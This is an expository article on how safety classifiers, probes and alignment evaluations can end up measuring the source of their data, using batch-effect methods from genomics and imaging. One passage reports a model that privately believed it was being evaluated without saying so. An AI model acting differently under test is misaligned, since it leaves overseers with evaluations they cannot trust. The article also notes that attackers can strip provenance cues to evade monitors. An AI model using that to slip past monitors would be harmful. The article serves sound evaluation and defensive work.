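# Detecting when alignment evaluations measure the source of their data

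## What it means for an evaluation to measure its data source

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system, or a piece of text going into or out of one, has a property such as harmfulness, honesty or answer quality. Most evaluations depend on labelled examples, and most collections of examples combine several sources, meaning groups of examples produced under the same conditions. For instance, some prompts may come from a university benchmark, some from a company's chat logs and some from another language model. If the differences between sources correlate with the labels, a classifier can get a high score by identifying where each example came from, and the score alone does not show that this has happened.

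Developers often build classifiers for harmful prompts by drawing the harmful examples from one set of datasets and the harmless ones from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, kept back a fifth of the examples for testing, and got accuracy above 98% with every combination they tried. They then tested classifiers on the same task with different datasets. One classifier, built on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, was trained on Alpaca (ordinary instructions) and ForbiddenQuestions (harmful ones). It scored 99.4% on the held-back examples from those two datasets, but 1.2% on AdvBench and 0.0% on HarmBench, neither of which was in its training data. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so the classifier labelled practically all of them harmless. That was one of the worst results, but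 across seven models and two training sets, no classifier caught more than 43.4% of AdvBench or 30.5% of HarmBench.

A collapse on new data does not prove that a classifier was recognising datasets, since the new prompts might simply be harder. Two further results make that difficult to believe here. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95% on the original datasets, so wording was enough to tell the files apart. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the originals called between 71% and 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts harmful. (The activations may still carry plenty of information about harm. The training data just gave the classifier no reason to use it when phrasing would do.)

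Datasets are often entirely malicious or entirely benign, which is dangerous because, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out, any feature that identifies such a dataset also predicts the label. The same problem occurs outside AI safety. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular fake-news corpus in which all 21,417 real articles come from the Reuters newswire and the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets. A classifier that saw only each article's subject tag separated the two perfectly. Deleting the tags, the agency's name and the duplicate articles barely lowered the score of a classifier that read the text, because house style runs through the whole article. On an independently built fact-checking benchmark, the same kind of classifier ranked true and false claims barely better than chance.

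### What rests on these measurements

Wang and colleagues' classifiers were probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls them, are the long lists of numbers a model computes between receiving words and producing them. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes about as accurate as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That work contributed to the probes Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe score above a set threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of a normal reply.

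A safety classifier reads a prompt or a response, and the system uses its output to decide whether to block, flag or answer. A reward model scores responses, and developers train it on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train the language model to produce more responses that score well. If the reward model has learned one annotator pool's formatting preferences, the language model will therefore learn them too.

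In a behavioural evaluation, the evaluator gives a model tasks and records what it does, such as how often it deceives a user or works around a restriction, and the developer weighs the results before a release. The model under test can recognise the source of the tasks too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into readable text during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the evaluation measures its behaviour on prompts that look like tests.

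Developers are likely to rely more on activations. So far they have been able to catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the worry at Anthropic that this will get harder as more of the reasoning goes unwritten. It notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy "white-box" monitors, which inspect activations directly. Nobody can check such a monitor by reading how it reaches its verdicts, so the case for trusting it rests largely on its scores on labelled data, which a source difference can make misleading.

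The people building these monitors know that a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. The Gemini work carries this risk because every dataset is either wholly harmless or wholly made up of attacks. Kramár and colleagues reduce it by including "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Security experts curated both these and the short attack prompts, so the vocabulary and the experts' habits appear in both classes. Their probes were still sensitive to how the data looked. A plain linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of very long ones, though a better design cut the miss rate on very long attacks to 3%. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes only on datasets that the probes had not trained on, and improved detection by appending a short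 instruction to classify the input. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no meaning attached, ranked prompts about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so they do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness.

### Notation

$X$ denotes the features of an example, meaning everything the instrument can take in, including words, layout, and activations. $Y$ denotes the intended property, which the evaluation is meant to measure, and $S$ denotes the source. The label in a dataset, written $\tilde{Y}$ where the distinction matters, is somebody's record of $Y$ and can differ from it.

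A provenance cue is any feature that reveals $S$. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. Confounding is the situation in which $S$ is associated with both the features and the label, so that source can pass for the intended property. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, draw it as $X \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$ (their letter for source is $Z$) and show how the shortcut works. Let $X_S$ be provenance cues that $Y$ itself does not affect, such as a habit of numbering every line. Then

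$$P(Y \mid X_S) = \sum_s P(Y \mid S=s)\,P(S=s \mid X_S).$$

The cue predicts a prompt's source, which in turn predicts its label. Suppose 90% of the prompts in file A and 10% of those in file B are harmful, and that a prompt with numbered lines comes from file A with probability 0.95. From the numbering alone, a classifier fitted to this data should estimate the probability of harm as 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the classifier is then deployed among users of whom 1% send harmful prompts, whatever their formatting, it will still return 0.86 for numbered lines, although the correct probability is 0.01.

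Tan and colleagues call a change in $P(Y \mid S)$ between training and use a provenance shift. For two sources, they measure the strength of the link between $S$ and $Y$ as the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. In this example, that is log 9, or about 2.2, in training and zero in use. In their own example, one site contributes hospital notes picked because they were likely to mention substance abuse, and later sends all its notes. A model trained on the earlier mix will predict substance abuse too often in that site's notes.

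Confounding is a property of data, and a model trained on confounded data may or may not exploit it. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, separates the two. It predicts the diagnosis from file size, image dimensions and compression settings alone. The neural networks under study never receive those features, because they work on decoded images resized to a fixed grid. Accurate prediction from file properties therefore shows how strongly source and diagnosis are associated in the data, but it does not show what a given network uses.

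### Three routes by which source gets in

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sorted the ways in which a patient's group membership can bias a medical imaging dataset. Their scheme carries over with source in place of group. Let $X_Y$ be the features that the intended property produces. In an unbiased dataset, provenance cues add nothing once $X_Y$ is known:

$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid X_Y, X_S) = P(\tilde{Y} \mid X_Y).$$

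The condition can fail because the label is more common in some sources than in others. Jones and colleagues call this a prevalence disparity. In their example, a set of skin-lesion images, unequal access to dermatologists skews how often each group's lesions turn out to be disease. Alignment data has the same problem when it combines a jailbreak collection, which is all harmful, with a log of customer-support chats, which is almost all harmless.

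An evaluation can also fail because the same content looks different from one source to the next, which is called a presentation disparity. Hospitals in different places may refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness, so the illness looks different on the scans. Similarly, in alignment data, a request for malware can be a one-line order in one dataset and a page of role-play in another.

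The people applying the labels may also follow different rules, which is called an annotation disparity. Jones and colleagues imagine software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports more accurately in English than in Spanish. In alignment data, one annotator pool might mark every question about picking locks as harmful, while another marks only those where the asker plans a burglary. $\tilde{Y}$ then differs from $Y$ on some examples, and a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly is wrong on those examples.

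The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Collecting more data or rebalancing it can help with prevalence disparities. For harmful presentation disparities, Jones and colleagues doubt that any current method works in general, short of collecting better data. Annotation disparities usually require relabelling under one policy, and until then evaluation results are hard to interpret because there is no reliable ground truth to compare against. For each kind of disparity, Jones and colleagues pair a legitimate case with an illegitimate one that cannot be distinguished from it using observational data. An auditor therefore has to find out how the dataset was made to decide which disparities should be removed.

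Real datasets usually mix all of this together. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents), compares performance on a random split with performance on unseen sources. The gap persisted under a control for class imbalance and the removal of seven kinds of construction marker. Other factors still varied with source, including how the attacks were built, the population of harmless skills, the labelling policy and the documentation style. The held-out sources also had very different proportions of malicious examples. The paper claims that performance is sensitive to source but doesn't claim a particular cause, which seems about right.

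### Batch effects and site effects

Biomedical researchers have long dealt with a version of this problem. A genomics laboratory may measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. It cannot process every sample at once, so it works in batches, and each batch may have its own technician, chemicals and machine settings, which affect the readings. A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from the measurement process rather than from the samples. If the laboratory runs all the cancer samples on Monday and all the healthy ones on Tuesday, a gene can look like a marker of cancer when its readings differ only because of how the laboratory processed the samples on each day. Brain imaging has a similar problem, called a site effect, because scanners at different hospitals produce somewhat different images of the same brain.

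Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, studied this in 27 neuroimaging datasets covering more than 1,700 people. In their simplest example, one site scans mostly younger people and another scans mostly older ones. Age and scanner both affect the measurements, so the raw difference between sites combines the two effects. The usual response is harmonization, adjusting the data to remove differences caused by the source while keeping real ones. It works best when the sources overlap, meaning that every kind of example that matters occurs in every source being compared. If only middle-aged people appear at both sites, a standard method can only estimate how everyone else would have looked on the other scanner. In one of their simulations, this estimate was so inaccurate that the adjustment reversed the difference between sites instead of removing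 it.

Fields such as medical imaging and genomics can offer evidence that alignment research mostly lacks. Researchers can scan the same person in every scanner and attribute differences between the scans to the scanners, provided the person has not changed between visits or the order was random. They can also create cases where the answer is known in advance, by adding a measured quantity of genetic material to a sample or including a batch effect of chosen size in a simulation. Journals have retracted papers whose biological finding turned out to be an artefact of how the data had been handled. The nearest equivalent in alignment is to send the same responses to two annotator pools, which is feasible, but researchers have no way to add a known amount of honesty to a response.

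### Where the analogy may fail

In text datasets, the differences between sources usually overlap with the property the evaluation is meant to measure. A collection of cyberattack requests differs from a collection of recipes mainly in topic, and topic is a large part of what makes the requests harmful. An analyst who removes every difference between the two collections therefore also removes much of the information about harm. Removing part of the intended property along with the source differences is called overcorrection. This problem doesn't arise when the source difference is unrelated to the property. For example, the day a laboratory processed a sample has no bearing on whether the patient has cancer, so an analyst loses nothing by removing its effect.

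Source differences are harder to interpret when the sources are annotators. If nurses and crowd workers disagree about which medical answer is better, they differ in judgement, and neither group is making a measurement error as a badly calibrated scanner would. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect clinical judgement should keep the nurses' preferences, but one who wants it to reflect what ordinary users find helpful might not.

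Medicine has such cases too, so the contrast is one of degree. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and Jones and colleagues warn that forcing a model to ignore signs of age in a brain scan would make its predictions worse. As a rule of thumb, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the link would still exist. AdvBench's phrasing would lose its link to harmful requests there, because real attackers have no reason to write that way, but the topic of cyberattacks would still be linked to them. For annotators' values, the answer depends on whose values the system is supposed to serve, which no statistic can determine. Even when the analyst knows what to preserve, measuring it may be a problem, because agreeing on the "topic" of a prompt is much harder than recording a patient's age.

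Finally, monitors face attackers who try to evade them, a difficulty with no counterpart in batch-effect research. If a monitor depends on a provenance cue, an attacker who discovers the cue can remove it from a harmful prompt. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do little against attackers who adapt in this way.

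## Checking whether the data can answer the question at all

An audit starts with a list of every recorded source variable. For a set of labelled prompts, these might include the original dataset, the collection date, the prompt template, the generating model, the annotator pool and the version of the labelling instructions. The auditor then counts how many examples with each label came from each source. This takes minutes and requires no model, and it sometimes shows that no further test on the same data can separate the source from the property the evaluation is meant to measure.

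### Three tables

Suppose an auditor has 200 prompts from two files, A and B, and a classifier that scores each prompt. Being harmful adds 2 points to a prompt's score, and coming from file A adds 3 because of that file's formatting.

| Balanced | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 50 | 50 |
| File B | 50 | 50 |

Here harmful prompts score 2 points more than harmless ones on average, which is correct. File A's extra points raise both averages equally.

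| Unbalanced | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 90 | 10 |
| File B | 10 | 90 |

Now the harmful prompts average 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 points above the baseline, and the harmless ones average 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The raw difference is therefore 4.4, more than double the true effect. The auditor can still recover the true effect by comparing harmful with harmless prompts inside each file, but that comparison depends heavily on the ten exceptions in each.

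| Fully separated | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 100 | 0 |
| File B | 0 | 100 |

The raw difference is now 5, and neither file contains both harmful and harmless examples to compare. Write $\beta$ for the effect of harmfulness and $\gamma$ for the effect of file A. The data determine only their sum, $\beta + \gamma = 5$. The true values, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 3$, fit the data, but so do 5 and 0, or 0 and 5. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in genomics, where anyone who tries to measure the difference between two treatments in such a design actually measures $(T_1 - T_2) + (B_1 - B_2)$, the treatment difference plus the batch difference.

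The problem remains even if the effects aren't additive. Fully separated data contain samples from only two distributions, $P(X \mid S=A, Y=1)$ and $P(X \mid S=B, Y=0)$. These distributions could be the same in a world where the features depend only on harmfulness and in one where they depend only on the file. Every possible dataset is then equally probable in both worlds. Any analysis is a function of the dataset, so it gives the same answer in both, and an answer of "harmfulness" or "file" is wrong in one of them. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better model will help. An auditor may know that harmful intent doesn't make people number their lines, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

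Wang and colleagues' training sets have this form, so a high score on held-out examples from the same files is no evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise harm.

### Studies with this design

*Transformation, normalization and batch effect in the analysis of mass spectrometry data* (Mertens, 2016) describes a study that compared proteins in samples from 175 patients and 242 healthy people. The laboratory spread the samples over six plates for the measuring instrument, and a classifier then sorted 97% of them correctly. The researchers later checked the design and found that all the patients' samples were on the first three plates and the healthy people's were on the later ones, so the classifier may have detected the disease, differences between the plates, or both. They abandoned the study and lost the time, money and samples they had put into it.

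When data come from many sources, the useful number is how many of those sources contain both labels. In Mertens's second case, a laboratory put 288 samples on 34 plates in order of arrival. Of these plates, 25 held only cases or only controls, and just two held appreciable numbers of both. The study found no clear difference between the groups. To see whether the design could explain this, Mertens simulated alternatives with the same 97 cases and 191 controls. Spreading a balanced mix across three plates revealed a real difference as often as putting every sample on one plate, however strong the plate effect. Putting all the cases on one plate and the controls on two others made it impossible to detect a difference. The actual design performed well when plate effects were small but badly when they were large.

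Documentation can be wrong about this. In 2007 Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the genes they tested differed in activity between people of European and Asian ancestry, and wrote that they had randomised sample processing to avoid batch effects. For *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007), Akey, Biswas and colleagues downloaded the raw files and read the date in each header. The laboratory had processed the European samples mainly in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006.

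With a less conservative method of counting, Akey and colleagues estimated that 78% of genes differed between the populations and 94% between processing years. When they controlled for year, the difference between populations fell to 0%. But year and population were almost the same variable, so controlling for year would remove any difference between the populations, even a real one. The European samples alone gave clearer evidence of a processing effect, because 79% of genes differed between processing years and ancestry can't explain that difference.

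In their reply, Spielman and Cheung agreed that batch and population were confounded and that the randomisation had not happened. They stood by their finding, partly because another group's published study had confirmed it. Citing a separate study was the right kind of defence, whatever that study's merits, because only evidence from outside the confounded data could settle the matter.

When a design is unbalanced but the groups and batches only partly coincide, an analysis can sometimes separate their effects. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* studied skin cells from people in three countries. The largest pattern in DNA accessibility was associated with ancestry, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for batch year. A smaller ancestry difference in gene expression remained after the same adjustment. The analysis could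 give different answers for accessibility and expression because batch year and ancestry did not coincide completely.

HH-RLHF, a well-known alignment dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, has a fully separated design. Its helpful part pairs ordinary requests with judgements of which response is more helpful, and its harmless part pairs prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour with judgements of which response is less harmful. The kind of prompt therefore always matches the annotator's objective. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used a version to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of responses to provocative prompts. They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the objective as an input. When trained on data with the original separation, all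 three scored just under 55% on the missing combinations, where guessing would get 50%. One of the three had an extra training objective that penalised it for encoding the kind of prompt, which helped a good deal when the training data contained some mismatched examples but not when it contained none.

### When a source effect is identifiable

For designs that are neither balanced nor fully separated, Bridgeford and colleagues borrow three conditions from causal inference, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state their equivalents for preference data. Let $M$ be the measurement (a classifier's score, say, or an annotator's rating) and $M(s)$ the measurement that an example would have received under source $s$. Let $C$ be everything else on record about the example, including its label. The conditions are

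$$M = M(S), \qquad 0 < P(S=s \mid C=c) < 1, \qquad M(s) \perp S \mid C,$$

for every source $s$ and every kind of example $c$ that matters. They are called consistency, overlap and ignorability. Together they give $E[M(s) \mid C=c] = E[M \mid S=s, C=c]$, so that an average the auditor can compute equals the average that would result from sending all examples of kind $c$ through source $s$. The difference between two such averages is the source effect.

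Consistency means that each example has a definite measurement under each source, and that the recorded measurement is the one for the source it came from. This makes sense for annotator pools, because someone could have sent the same response to the other pool. It makes less sense for whole datasets, because nobody can say what an AdvBench prompt would have looked like if the makers of Alpaca had written it. An auditor can often avoid this problem by replacing "dataset" with features that someone could have changed separately, such as the template or the generating model. The condition also fails when one name covers several sources, for instance if "crowd workers" means two vendors with different instructions.

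The source-by-label table checks overlap only for the label. If the harmful prompts in file A are all about malware and those in file B are all about self-harm, the table can be balanced even though the two sets of harmful prompts share no topic. The auditor should therefore repeat the count within each topic, language and range of lengths. Requiring exact overlap is impractical for text, since two datasets will share few prompts word for word. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap only in the underlying features that influence people's judgements, which assumes that someone knows what those features are.

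Weak overlap, where every combination of ratings is possible in principle but some are rare, can also make a reward model less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset where ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63, and built training sets with different correlations between the two. A reward model trained at 0.6 chose the better response 67.8% of the time on new examples with the same correlation, but 59.7% where the correlation was negative. The corresponding figures for a model trained on uncorrelated ratings were 69.3% and 64.5%, so the correlation in the training data accounts for only part of the drop.

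Ignorability means that no unrecorded factor influences both an example's source and its measurement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users write prompts and then rate the responses. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. If nobody records who is an expert, jargon will seem to improve answers for everyone. Recording expertise or assigning prompts to raters at random would help. An auditor can't check ignorability by counting, unlike overlap, and has to argue for it from how the data was produced.

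### Four designs, and the option of no answer

Bridgeford and colleagues distinguish four designs for comparing sources. An auditor might want to know, for example, whether a classifier scores a vendor's prompts higher than prompts from chat logs just because of their source.

In an associational design, the auditor compares the average scores of the two sources. Any difference is a source effect only if both sources contain the same mix of prompts. A conditional design adds a regression on recorded characteristics such as length, as the most common version of the ComBat correction does. If the vendor's prompts are all short and the logged ones all long, the regression still produces a number, by extrapolating each source's trend to lengths for which it has no data. In an adjusted design, the auditor first discards prompts that have no counterpart in the other source. The result then holds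 for the kinds of prompt that remain, though an unrecorded difference can still bias it. A cross-over design also removes most unrecorded differences, because every item goes through every source, as when two annotator pools rate the same responses.

Bridgeford and colleagues ran conditional and adjusted tests on all 351 pairs of their 27 brain-imaging datasets. The only characteristics on record for every dataset were age, sex and continent. For the adjusted test, they fitted a regression that used these to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each dataset, and dropped people for whom any of the probabilities was unusually low or high. When they wanted to correct the data and not just test it, they also matched people to a reference dataset, exactly on sex and continent where possible and very closely on age. If fewer than 30 people were left, the software stopped and gave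 no answer. (They describe 30 as a default, not a strict criterion.)

The adjusted test gave no answer for 242 of the 351 pairs and found a difference between datasets in 66% of the other 109. The conditional test found a difference in 27% of comparisons, and almost never when the two datasets had little overlap or came from different continents. A researcher might well take a failure to find a difference as permission to pool two datasets, even though it does not show that the two scanners agree. Bridgeford and colleagues argue that for many of these pairs, even unlimited data from the same kinds of people would not reveal whether there was a batch effect. For example, one dataset contained only women and another only men, with no ages in common.

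Even 242 may be too low, because only three characteristics were recorded and recording more can only reduce the overlap. Checking more characteristics of prompts can likewise only reduce their overlap, so an auditor who has checked only label and topic should treat the overlap as an upper limit. The adjusted design also supports a narrower conclusion. If matching leaves only people aged 20 to 25, the result applies only to that age group. Similarly, an audit left with only short English prompts about malware can't support conclusions about other prompts.

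### Sources that nobody recorded

Some sources leave no trace in the metadata. A vendor may have replaced half its annotators midway through a project without telling anyone. Two of Akey's co-authors published a method for such cases later in 2007. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, model the value of feature $i$ in example $j$ as

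$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + f_i(y_j) + \sum_k \lambda_{ki} h_{kj} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a baseline, $f_i(y_j)$ is the effect of the property, and $e_{ij}$ is noise specific to the feature. The $h_k$ are the surrogate variables, which are patterns across examples that many features share. They don't have to match real causes such as age or batch one to one, as long as together they account for the same variation.

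Surrogate variable analysis first estimates the property's effect on each feature and subtracts it. It then looks for shared patterns in what is left and keeps those that explain more variation than patterns in shuffled data. Subtracting the property's effect also removes any part of a hidden source that correlates with the property. To recover that part, the method finds the features most closely associated with each pattern and estimates the pattern again from their original values. The analyst then includes these new estimates, called surrogate variables, in any later regression.

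Estimating a hidden source from the data can work surprisingly well when source and property are only partly confounded. Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies in which a hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.5 with disease. Their estimate of that factor, called a surrogate variable, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true factor. They also withheld tissue type from an analysis of 133 kidney samples, and the top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type.

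The method relies on the hidden source affecting many features and on the analyst having modelled the property correctly. It also needs source and property to differ somewhere. In a fully separated design, the first step attributes the whole source effect to the property and subtracts it, so the search finds no source difference in the averages, which an auditor could mistake for a clean result. For less extreme designs, *Causality and Surrogate Variable Analysis* (2017) cautions that the estimates may be inaccurate because the method allows the property and the hidden factors to be correlated without modelling how. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2015) offers a sounder basis for adjustment if the researcher knows of some negative controls, which here are features that the property does not directly affect. In gene studies, researchers often have candidates, but it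 is harder to name a feature of a language model's activations that harmfulness certainly does not affect.

The opposite mistake is to treat the property, or part of it, as a hidden batch. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data "cleaning" on biological discovery*, applied surrogate variable analysis to stem cells and specified only the treatment as an effect to preserve. They found 27 surrogate variables. One gene on the Y chromosome was over 256 times as active in cell lines from men as in those from women. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the surrogate variables, and reappeared when they also specified sex as an effect to preserve.

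The method did what they had asked, since sex affects many genes and they had not mentioned it. An auditor who describes harmfulness as a yes-or-no label runs the same risk. The differences between fraud, malware and self-harm, or between mild and severe cases, probably affect many activations at once. Because the label doesn't capture these differences, they would look just like an unrecorded source. Jaffe and colleagues warn against exploring cleaned data for effects that the cleaning was not set up to protect. Anyone with a new question has to clean the original data again.

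### Deciding which source differences are nuisance

What to preserve depends on what the evaluation is for and can't be determined from the data. The auditor can apply the rule of thumb from Jones and colleagues and write down which source differences should persist where the system will be used, preferably before seeing how any correction changes the scores.

Disagreement between annotators is the hardest case. Some of it is plainly error. If a script deletes a user's files and a pool of annotators says it doesn't, the pool is wrong. Annotators also get tired, misread things or follow instructions that the developer has since replaced. Jones and colleagues give a similar example, in which a past labelling policy led to underdiagnosis in some groups. If the policy won't apply in future, a model shouldn't reproduce it. If differences between pools are errors of this kind, they are a batch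 effect, and averaging or relabelling improves the data.

People can want different things, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a model trained on average preferences may serve some groups badly. They cite earlier work showing that averaging over such hidden differences amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. For example, suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins seven pairwise comparisons and A wins six, so B ranks first, although three of the five annotators prefer A to B.

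An auditor can reasonably treat disagreement between annotators as error if it would disappear once they had the same facts and instructions. If it would persist, the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should serve, and averaging the ratings is one such decision. But this test works only if the annotator pools rated comparable material. When experts and novices have each rated answers to their own questions, as in the medical example, a difference in their ratings could come from the questions or from the raters. The auditor therefore needs to tabulate how often each pool rated each kind of prompt before interpreting any disagreement.

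## Finding out whether the source can be read from the data

If each label occurs in more than one source, the auditor can test whether the source can still be predicted among examples with the same label. Biomedical researchers have several tools for this, all of which need a table of numbers with one row per example and a record of each example's source. The auditor therefore first has to decide how to turn the examples into numbers.

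For text, the simplest features are counts of words and two-word phrases, plus a few measures of layout, such as length and the number of bullet points. A text-embedding model, which converts a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its content and style, can pick up cues that counts miss. For a probe, the right features are the activations at the layer it reads, combined across the words of the prompt as the probe combines them. Testing the text as well is useful because an auditor who can predict the source from phrase counts can list the phrases. In every case, the tests should use only what the audited classifier receives.

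### Plots and variance shares

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the examples differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The auditor plots the examples along the first two directions and colours each point by source. If the colours form separate clusters, source, or something associated with it, is among the largest differences in the data. Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, also recommend a heatmap of the correlations between examples, in which an unwanted source difference can appear as blocks.

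A plot without separate clouds is only weak evidence that the source can't be read from the data, because the first two principal components show only the largest differences. These differences may reflect text length if the plot uses word counts, or topic if it uses embeddings. In activations, a few dimensions often vary far more than the rest and dominate the plot unless the auditor rescales the dimensions first.

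A variance share puts a number on the same idea. For feature $j$, let $\bar{x}_{sj}$ be the average in source $s$, which has $n_s$ examples, and $\bar{x}_j$ the overall average. The share of the variance that source explains is

$$R_j^2 = \frac{\sum_s n_s(\bar{x}_{sj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}.$$

The auditor can estimate the share of each feature's variation that the source explains, then average it over features. Principal variance component analysis (PVCA) instead estimates this share for each leading principal component and weights it by how much variation that component captures. Guided principal component analysis (gPCA) compares the variation along the direction in which the source averages differ most with the variation along the first ordinary principal component.

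The source can be easy to identify even when it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose two equally large sources differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 1,000 independent features. Source then explains about 1% of the variance, but the small differences add up, and the best possible classifier would identify the source correctly 99.9% of the time. A large share can also arise by chance. If an auditor randomly assigns 30 examples to ten sources, source will explain 9/29 (31%) of the variance on average. Talbot and Ke (2026), in *Detecting Batch Heterogeneity via Likelihood Clustering*, warn that measures of this kind become unstable in genetic tests, where a batch may have 20 to 30 samples and many more features.

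### Source classifiers

The most direct test is to train a classifier to predict which source an example came from. The auditor takes examples with one label, say the harmful prompts, and sets some aside for testing. Related examples, such as paraphrases of one prompt or turns from one conversation, must all go on the same side of the split, or the classifier can succeed by recognising near-duplicates. The auditor then trains a simple model on the rest and calculates its balanced accuracy on the test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each source, so a large source doesn't dominate the result.

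The auditor shuffles the source labels, retrains the classifier and scores it again, perhaps 999 times, to see how well the same procedure does by chance. If the data contain whole conversations, all turns in a conversation should keep the same label. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$, so 999 shuffles can give a value as low as 0.001. The accuracy matters too, because with 10,000 test examples, 51.5% would be clearly better than guessing between two sources, but such a weak cue could hardly explain a safety classifier's high score.

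Working within one label matters because the property itself can reveal the source. With the unbalanced table above, a classifier that recognised harm perfectly and ignored everything else could assign every harmful prompt to file A and every harmless one to file B, and get 180 of the 200 right. Its 90% accuracy, against a shuffled baseline near 50%, would look like strong evidence of provenance cues, although the classifier used none. Its balanced accuracy on the harmful prompts alone would be 50%.

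In a fully separated design, no label has examples from both files, so the auditor can't run this test. The auditor could still train a classifier to tell several harmful datasets apart. That would show whether such datasets have recognisable styles, but not whether style or harm separates them from the harmless ones. Even in a balanced design, the source classifier may be relying on a difference in topic, so the auditor should repeat the test within each topic.

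### Neighbourhood measures

Single-cell genomics measures gene activity in individual cells. Researchers who merge its datasets want cells of the same type to mix regardless of batch, and they often check this by counting the batches among each cell's nearest neighbours. The same calculation works on embeddings of prompts.

The k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test (kBET) compares the mix of sources in a neighbourhood with the mix in the whole dataset. If two sources are equally common overall, 50 neighbours should include about 25 from each. A neighbourhood with 40 and 10 gives a chi-squared statistic of 15²/25 + 15²/25 = 18, far above the 3.84 needed to reject even mixing at the 5% level. kBET reports the fraction of sampled neighbourhoods that fail. The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) estimates how many sources a neighbourhood effectively contains. If $p_s$ is the proportion of neighbours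 from source $s$, with closer neighbours counting for more, then

$$\text{LISI} = \frac{1}{\sum_s p_s^2}.$$

Two equally common sources give 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.22.

Both measures can count a real difference in content as a source difference. If one dataset contains more fraud prompts than another, neighbourhoods of fraud prompts will contain more of that dataset's examples, even if the fraud prompts in both are written the same way. CiLISI, a version of LISI, avoids this by working within each cell type, and an auditor can work within each combination of label and topic. The choice of neighbourhood size also matters. In raw activations with thousands of dimensions, distances between examples can become so similar that the nearest examples are barely closer than the others, so it is usually better to reduce the number of dimensions first, although this may discard the cue.

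The batch silhouette measures distances instead of counting neighbours. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the others from its own source and $b_i$ its average distance to examples from the nearest other source. The silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

Researchers invented the silhouette to judge whether a clustering algorithm had found well-separated groups, with values near 1 indicating good separation. To measure mixing instead, researchers average $1-|s_i|$ within each cell type, where $s_i$ is the silhouette of cell $i$, so that 1 means perfect mixing.

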